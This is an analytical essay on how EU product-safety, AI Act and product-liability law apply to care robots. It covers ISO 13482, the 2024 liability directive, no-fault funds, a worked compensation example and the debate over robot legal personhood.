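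The machinery row includes the word "probably" because the machinery rules exclude ordinary household appliances, which fall under the laws on electrical and radio equipment. The maker of a small robot might argue that it is a household appliance, like a vacuum cleaner, but this would be hard to argue for a robot that lifts people.

If a robot has a heart monitor, an independent body has to check the device before it goes on sale, because software that monitors physiological processes belongs at least to class IIa, a medium-risk category. That check can also make the robot's AI "high-risk" under the AI Act. The Act's original text treats AI in a product as high-risk if the product laws it lists require an outside check and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties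 will not yet apply when a robot bought this winter arrives. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

The robot's conversation is not a safety component, so a talking companion for a lonely person may fall outside the high-risk rules. Some of the Act's bans still apply, including the ban on AI systems that exploit weaknesses due to age or disability to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Employers are also banned from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A nursing home could breach this ban if its robot reads the faces of everyone in the room, including staff.

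*Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* calls the Machinery Regulation a limited and conservative answer to the European Parliament's 2017 call for a law on smart robots, which was made with care homes and hospitals in mind. It also acknowledges that robots have spread through such places more slowly than people expected in 2017. The regulation's caution has therefore done less harm than it might have.

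### Technical standards and who writes them

Bertolini and Palmerini thought the product directives were too general to make robots safe. The medical-device directive covered both exoskeletons and surgical gloves, and the machinery directive covered almost anything with a moving part. They proposed that expert bodies write narrow technical standards for each class of robot and revise them constantly, and that a binding law require producers to comply. This would also let lawmakers treat safety separately from compensation. Standards are now normally voluntary, but if a maker follows one that the EU has officially recognised, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

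The revision of the main standard for care robots has not borne out the hopes expressed in the RoboLaw guidelines. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), known as ISO 13482, deals in particular with three types of robot. Mobile servant robots fetch and carry, physical assistant robots support the user's body, and person carrier robots transport people. Companion robots are not among the three. ISO marked the standard for revision in July 2021. In June 2026, more than twelve years after the first edition, it still listed the second, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, as a final draft awaiting approval. Home robots acquired language models in the years between the first edition and that draft.

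The new edition is also broader, although Bertolini and Palmerini wanted narrower standards. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use, so a home helper and a hotel delivery robot will share a standard. BSI, the British standards body, cites the growth of the service-robot market as part of the background to the change. The draft pays more attention to physical contact between people and robots, which is welcome for care. It still excludes medical and industrial robots, and ISO's 2024 draft set no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people. Robot-Era's outdoor robot would need other rules for crossing a road, and makers of person carriers could lose the standard they have now. Buyers who rely on the label "ISO 13482" should ask which edition the maker used and which type of robot it tested.

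Bertolini and Palmerini also recognise that standards raise a question of legitimacy, because private bodies write them. They doubt whether these bodies would put constitutional values ahead of self-interest, and they add that standards for safe design do not address ethical concerns. In *Robots, standards and the law*, Fosch Villaronga and Golia (2019) describe private standards as competing with public policymaking. The objection about legitimacy is strongest when a standard has to set how much risk a frail person should accept to walk alone, because engineers can measure the force of a collision but have no special authority to decide what risk is acceptable.

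A related problem is that people usually have to pay to read standards. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission should have released four standards, mostly on toy safety, because officially recognised standards form part of EU law and citizens have an interest in knowing that law. An association of older people that wanted to challenge a robot standard would therefore have a good argument for being allowed to read it.

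### Psychological hazards

Salvini uses "hard threats" for physical dangers, such as a blow from a robot's arm, which engineers can measure with a test dummy. He contrasts them with "soft threats", which build up through long contact with a robot and affect how users think and feel. Deception is a soft threat, and a care robot might also cause distress when the company withdraws it, or fear when it approaches in the dark. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch Villaronga find that the existing rules deal mainly with physical safety, although robots also interact with people socially.

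The law has begun to change. The Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to take account of the psychological stress that interacting with a machine may cause. The General Product Safety Regulation already requires them to consider older and disabled consumers when judging whether a product is safe. These duties will be hard to enforce without a way to measure the harm. Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals (2019) report that therapy with robots has no generally accepted quantitative methods of evaluation and that research tends to concentrate on benefits. Trials of companion robots could help by recording harms as carefully as drug trials do, including how users react when the robot is taken away.

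### Assessing one robot in one place

Fosch Villaronga, whose doctoral thesis examined personal care robots, argues that legal work on robots has relied too much on general principles. A designer cannot tell from a principle such as respect for dignity how close a robot may come to someone's bed. According to the thesis, regulators in care face uncertain risks and effects that nobody yet knows. Fosch Villaronga instead proposes an impact assessment, in which someone identifies the risks of a particular robot in its setting and decides how to reduce them.

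The criticism is fair for much of RoboLaw's discussion of privacy but less so for its method, because the project rejected a single law for all robots and examined them case by case. Koops and colleagues likewise say that care robots' uses vary too widely for general rules to settle how the robots should comply with fundamental rights, and they recommend guidelines for different contexts. An impact assessment is more specific still, because it examines the individual ward or living room, where a loose rug or a resident's fear of machines may matter more than anything in the guidelines.

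EU law requires such assessments only in part. The GDPR's assessment covers the processing of personal data, so it may miss a resident's fear of the robot. The AI Act requires a broader assessment of fundamental rights from public bodies and some private providers of public services, but not for AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. Most care robots will therefore be exempt. A care authority can still carry out an assessment voluntarily, and should not leave it to the supplier, which has an interest in selling the robot. In a private home, the user has no duty to carry one out, so the authority or insurer that pays for the robot is the obvious choice to do it.

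## Deciding who pays when a care robot causes harm

Since 1985, product liability law in Europe has let people injured by a defective product claim compensation from its maker without showing that the maker was careless. The rule comes from Directive 85/374/EEC, which the RoboLaw researchers wrote about as it stood in 2014. Its replacement, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The old directive still governs robots sold before then.

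### What the victim must prove under the 1985 directive

The victim has to prove the damage, the defect, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to Aprea, the Guidelines describe this burden of proof as too heavy for someone injured by a care robot. For example, a woman whose robot turns and hits her doesn't know whether its software failed, a sensor was dirty, or she stepped into the path of a machine that was working properly. To find out, she needs an expert with access to data that the maker holds.

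Even if she proves all three, the maker can use the development risk defence by showing that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. Aprea reports a concern in the Guidelines that this could give makers a kind of immunity, because little was established in 2014 about how care robots behave in use. Bertolini and Palmerini add a related reason, that robots with many functions may have effects nobody can foresee.

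The fear seems exaggerated. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of industry practice. A maker also has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect, not just that nobody could have predicted a particular movement. A company that puts a language model in a robot today knows that such models sometimes do unexpected things, so if it sells the robot without a reliable way to stop it near a person, that weakness is discoverable. Finland and Luxembourg have used an option in the directive to exclude the defence.

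Courts have also made proof easier since the Guidelines appeared. Chambers' *Defective by design* describes two rulings of the Court of Justice. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court held that a pacemaker could count as defective if it belonged to a group of products with an unusually high failure rate, without proof that the particular device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), it let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused the harm, even without scientific consensus. If one model of robot has knocked over dozens of people, the next victim might rely on the first ruling, although a court could treat a household robot less strictly because, unlike a pacemaker, it is not inside the body.

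### The deterrence argument

Bertolini and Palmerini also criticize product liability more broadly. They argue that it has not made products noticeably safer and has in some cases discouraged companies from developing useful ones. In theory, it fails to improve safety because a maker that must pay even for unavoidable accidents cannot prevent them by being more careful, so it buys more insurance and raises its prices. They add that disputes over a product's design are expensive, so a smaller share of the money spent reaches victims, and some victims never sue.

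The RoboLaw guidelines propose binding technical standards for each class of robot, so that liability rules would only have to compensate victims. Once a robot met the standards, lawmakers could exempt its maker from claims or cap the damages the maker pays. According to the guidelines, however, a high cap would not reassure the maker, a low one would leave the victim undercompensated, and the victim would still have to win in court.

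The RoboLaw guidelines cite American aviation as evidence that an exemption need not lead to more deaths, since accidents did not increase after a 1994 law limited claims against makers of small aircraft. The law protects makers only once an aircraft is eighteen years old. The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents fell because the aircraft's users took more care. This is a poor precedent for care robots, because a pilot can have an engine inspected, but a man with dementia cannot compensate for a badly designed robot by being more careful.

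The argument also fits care robots less well than driverless cars and prostheses, for which the project mainly developed it. If the development risk defence gives makers near-immunity, fear of liability can hardly be keeping them out of the market. Uncertainty might still deter them, but people in many European countries have rarely sued under the 1985 directive. The slow revision of ISO 13482 is also a reason not to rely on standards alone for safety.

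### What changes on 9 December 2026

The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", and the old one to products placed on the market before that date, so neither covered a robot first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in May, changed the wording to "after 8 December". The European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, still gives the uncorrected version.

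Which rules apply depends on when the maker or importer first supplied the individual robot, including to a shop. If a dealer received it in November and sells it in January, the old rules apply. Buyers this winter should therefore ask for the date of first supply in writing. An owner of an older robot might argue that a later software update is a new product, but no court has ruled on this.

EU countries also have to write the directive into national law by 9 December. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria is late, and its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another, so until Austria passes its law, victims there will have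 to rely on the existing Austrian statute, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

For care robots, the new directive makes these changes:

- Software counts as a product, whether or not it comes inside a machine. The maker remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
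- Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and the specific needs of its intended users. A robot sold for frail people therefore has to be safe for frail people. If its purpose is to prevent harm, as with a fall alarm, failing to do so also counts towards a finding of defect.
- Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes a defect.
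- The court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim who shows that a defect or causal link is likely can have it presumed. The maker can rebut all of these presumptions.
- Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm. A user who develops an anxiety disorder after a defective robot knocks her down could claim for it, but ordinary sadness when a company withdraws her companion robot would not qualify.

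The development risk defence remains, but it is narrower. A maker that still controls the robot through updates is held to scientific knowledge from that whole period, not just from the day of sale. Countries may also abolish the defence for specific categories of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. A government that shares the concern about immunity raised in the RoboLaw guidelines could do so for care robots, after notifying the Commission.

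### Recorders, insurance and funds

To help victims prove their case, RoboLaw's lawyers proposed that care robots carry an event recorder, like an aircraft's black box, to store what the robot sensed, the commands it received and the choices it made. This is probably their most useful proposal, but it only helps people who can access the data. Bertolini and Palmerini note that the da Vinci surgical robot records every command, but that hospitals and patients normally can't get the data. They recommend access on simple request, a rule that care robots also need.

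The new directive requires makers to disclose evidence they have but not to create any. If a company keeps no log, anyone its robot harms must rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases. A buyer can close this gap with a contract that requires a recorder and gives the user a right to obtain the data. Because a recorder also captures private life at home, it should keep only data from the minutes around a collision or an emergency stop. The data may show that the user was at fault, which disadvantages that user but gives makers a reason to accept recorders.

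Users can also insure themselves. First-party insurance pays for the user's own injuries, and third-party insurance pays when the robot hurts someone else, such as a visitor. Both can cover accidents not caused by a defect, which product liability does not. Bertolini and Palmerini expect users to buy more of both if it is hard to hold makers liable. They consider this undesirable because it leaves most of the cost with old and disabled people, who may need protection themselves. Frail people may also pay more for first-party insurance, since the same collision would injure them more badly.

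A lack of accident data can also make robots hard to insure in practice. Bertolini, Salvini and colleagues (2016) explain in *On Robots and Insurance* that an insurer sets its premium from the likelihood and severity of accidents, and will probably refuse cover without data. Their own institute had this problem with DustCart, a robot that collected rubbish from 24 families and 10 businesses in the Italian village of Peccioli in the summer of 2010. The insurer extended the institute's general policy for an extra sum, which it had to set without accident data. That was tolerable for a supervised test of under two months. A care authority with a thousand robots is in a better position than any single user, because it can collect its own accident figures and negotiate one policy for everyone.

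A no-fault scheme compensates victims whether or not the robot was defective. The victim applies to a fund, shows that the accident involved a robot, and receives money quickly, though usually less than a court would award. New Zealand has the most comprehensive scheme, and Sweden and France have narrower ones. Bertolini and Palmerini recommend such a fund for prostheses, paid for by a levy on each device and perhaps by the state, and they would bar users from suing the maker. They chose a fund over private insurance partly because prostheses have too few users to interest insurers. That reasoning applies equally to an unusual care robot, but they leave the choice open for care robots because they consider the machines too varied.

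The new EU directive forbids national laws that exclude or limit the maker's liability to the victim, so the exemption RoboLaw proposed would require new EU legislation. The directive expressly allows compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, for victims who find no liable party or whose defendant is insolvent. A country could probably also set up a broader fund that pays whether or not the robot was defective, as long as victims keep their right to sue.

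Long-term care insurance would pay for the robot rather than for the harm it causes. People would join early in life, perhaps with a tax break, and the policy would later buy or lease a robot as an alternative to an expensive nursing home. This would not help people who are already old. Insurers would also have a reason to prefer a cheap robot to costly hours of human help, so a policy should let the insured person choose between them. But an insurer that buys robots in bulk could include accident cover in the lease, which would relieve users of the burden that worries Bertolini and Palmerini.

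### A fall at home

Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone with a robot that cost €6,000. Eight months after she bought it, the maker installs an update overnight. The next morning the robot turns too early while carrying a cup, knocks her over and pulls down her television. Treatment and extra care cost €24,000, a court in her country would award €12,000 for pain, and the television was worth €1,500. Her losses total €37,500, excluding damage to the robot itself, which neither directive covers.

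Under the 1985 directive, she has to prove that the update made the robot defective. The maker can argue that the defect did not exist when the robot was sold, which is a complete defence. Her lawyer puts her chances at 30%. If she wins, she gets €37,000, because the directive excludes the first €500 of property damage in countries such as Austria. If she loses, she pays €10,000 in legal costs.

Under the 2024 directive, the maker cannot use the date of the update as a defence. The injured woman can ask for the robot's logs, and the court may presume a defect if the turn was an obvious malfunction. The directive also removes the €500 deduction. Her lawyer now puts her chances of winning at 60%, because the maker may still show that she stepped backwards into the robot.

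A no-fault fund pays 80% of her losses, or €30,000, once she shows that the robot was involved.

| Route | Chance of payment | Payment | Cost if she loses | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 directive | 30% | €37,000 | €10,000 | €4,100 |
| 2024 directive | 60% | €37,500 | €10,000 | €18,500 |
| No-fault fund | Certain | €30,000 | None | €30,000 |

These figures are invented, but they show why someone with a good claim under the old law might reasonably decide not to sue. The new law makes her claim worth more than four times as much on average. She would still do better with the fund unless she had more than about an 84% chance of winning in court.

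The fund has to charge for this. If it covers 20,000 robots and one in 500 causes such an accident each year, it pays 40 claims of €30,000, or €1.2 million. Adding 15% for administration makes €1.38 million, which is €69 per robot per year. If the accident rate were one in 100, the fee would be €345. Nobody knows the true rate, so the fund has to guess at first, as a private insurer would, but it can adjust the fee each year as claims come in.

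Another weakness of a flat fee is that the maker of a dangerous robot pays no more than the maker of a safe one. The fund could charge more for models with more accidents. It could also pay the woman first and then take over her claim against the maker, as the new directive allows. If it recovered its €30,000 in ten of the forty cases, the fee would drop to €54 before legal costs, and makers would still pay for their defects. This seems better for care robots than RoboLaw's combination of a fund and an exemption.

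### The same fall in a nursing home

If the woman lives in a nursing home, she may also be able to sue the home for breach of contract or negligence, for instance if it ran the robot at full speed in a crowded corridor. The new directive leaves such claims to national law, but it does not let the maker pay her less because the home was partly to blame. If a court considers the home 40% responsible, she can still collect the full €37,500 from the maker, which may then be able to recover €15,000 from the home under national rules.

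In RoboLaw's proposal for surgical robots, Bertolini and Palmerini suggest that the patient should sue the hospital when the machine fails, and that the hospital should then sue the maker. If care homes followed this model, the resident would have one defendant, the home, which she already knows and which has lawyers and maintenance records. But she may be reluctant to sue the people who wash and feed her, and a small home may not have the money to compensate her. The model works better if the home must have insurance and the resident can still sue the maker directly.

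A care home can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. Replacing the language model that directs the robot's movements might count as such a modification. Homes should get the maker's written consent before making a change of this kind. Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a resident can claim for a damaged television, but the home needs to cover its own losses, such as a broken hoist, by contract.

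The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made negligence claims against the home slightly easier. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal makes only a modest difference to care, since many companion robots would not have counted as high-risk. But a resident who blames the home must still prove her case under rules that differ from country to country.

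### Legal personhood

The most controversial proposal for care robots was to let a robot hold its own assets and debts in law, as a company does. Bertolini and Palmerini present this as a practical device that does not imply robots are conscious. The robot would pay for any harm it caused from capital someone had given it, and perhaps from fees it earned. Investors could own shares in the robot, and it could make authorised purchases, such as the groceries that Robot-Era's outdoor machine collects. Bertolini and Palmerini concede that insurance could achieve some of this.

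This concession damages the case for robot personhood, because each robot would need at least €37,500 of its own to pay for the fall described above, more than six times its price. If one robot in 500 causes such a fall each year, an insurer could pool the risk and cover the same loss for €75 per robot a year plus costs. A robot with less capital would go bankrupt after one bad accident, and the victim would bear the rest of the loss while the people behind the robot were protected. A robot doesn't need personhood to shop either, since the law can treat an order placed by a machine as its owner's order.

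The European Parliament's legal affairs committee nevertheless discussed legal personhood for robots in a 2016 draft report. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, responded that personhood "is the solution to a problem that doesn't exist", because humans are the responsible agents. The French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans also rejected the idea that year, in a study the committee had commissioned. She argued that a company can act in law only because humans act for it, and that an autonomous robot would have nobody in that role.

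In February 2017, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* asked the Commission to consider options including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. The resolution was not binding. Parliament was more cautious about care robots, welcoming machines that assist and monitor people but warning that replacing human contact could dehumanise care.

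In Robohub's *The legal issues of robotics* (2017), Bertolini defended the resolution's version of personhood as purely functional, a tool for registering, insuring and managing some devices. By then he thought it particularly suited AI without a body, a retreat from proposing it for care robots. He also favoured placing liability on whoever can best reduce the risk and insure against it, which for a care robot is rarely the person receiving care.

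In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics from 14 European countries signed an open letter to the Commission against electronic personhood. They argued that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that a company, unlike a robot, has people behind it who direct it. The first argument is much less convincing now than it was then. The second is stronger against Parliament's resolution than against RoboLaw's proposal, which would put a human funder behind the robot. RoboLaw's proposal fails mainly because insurance is cheaper and protects victims better.

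The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. An expert group it appointed concluded in 2019 that robots did not need legal personality for liability purposes, and in October 2020 Parliament took the same view in a resolution on liability for AI.
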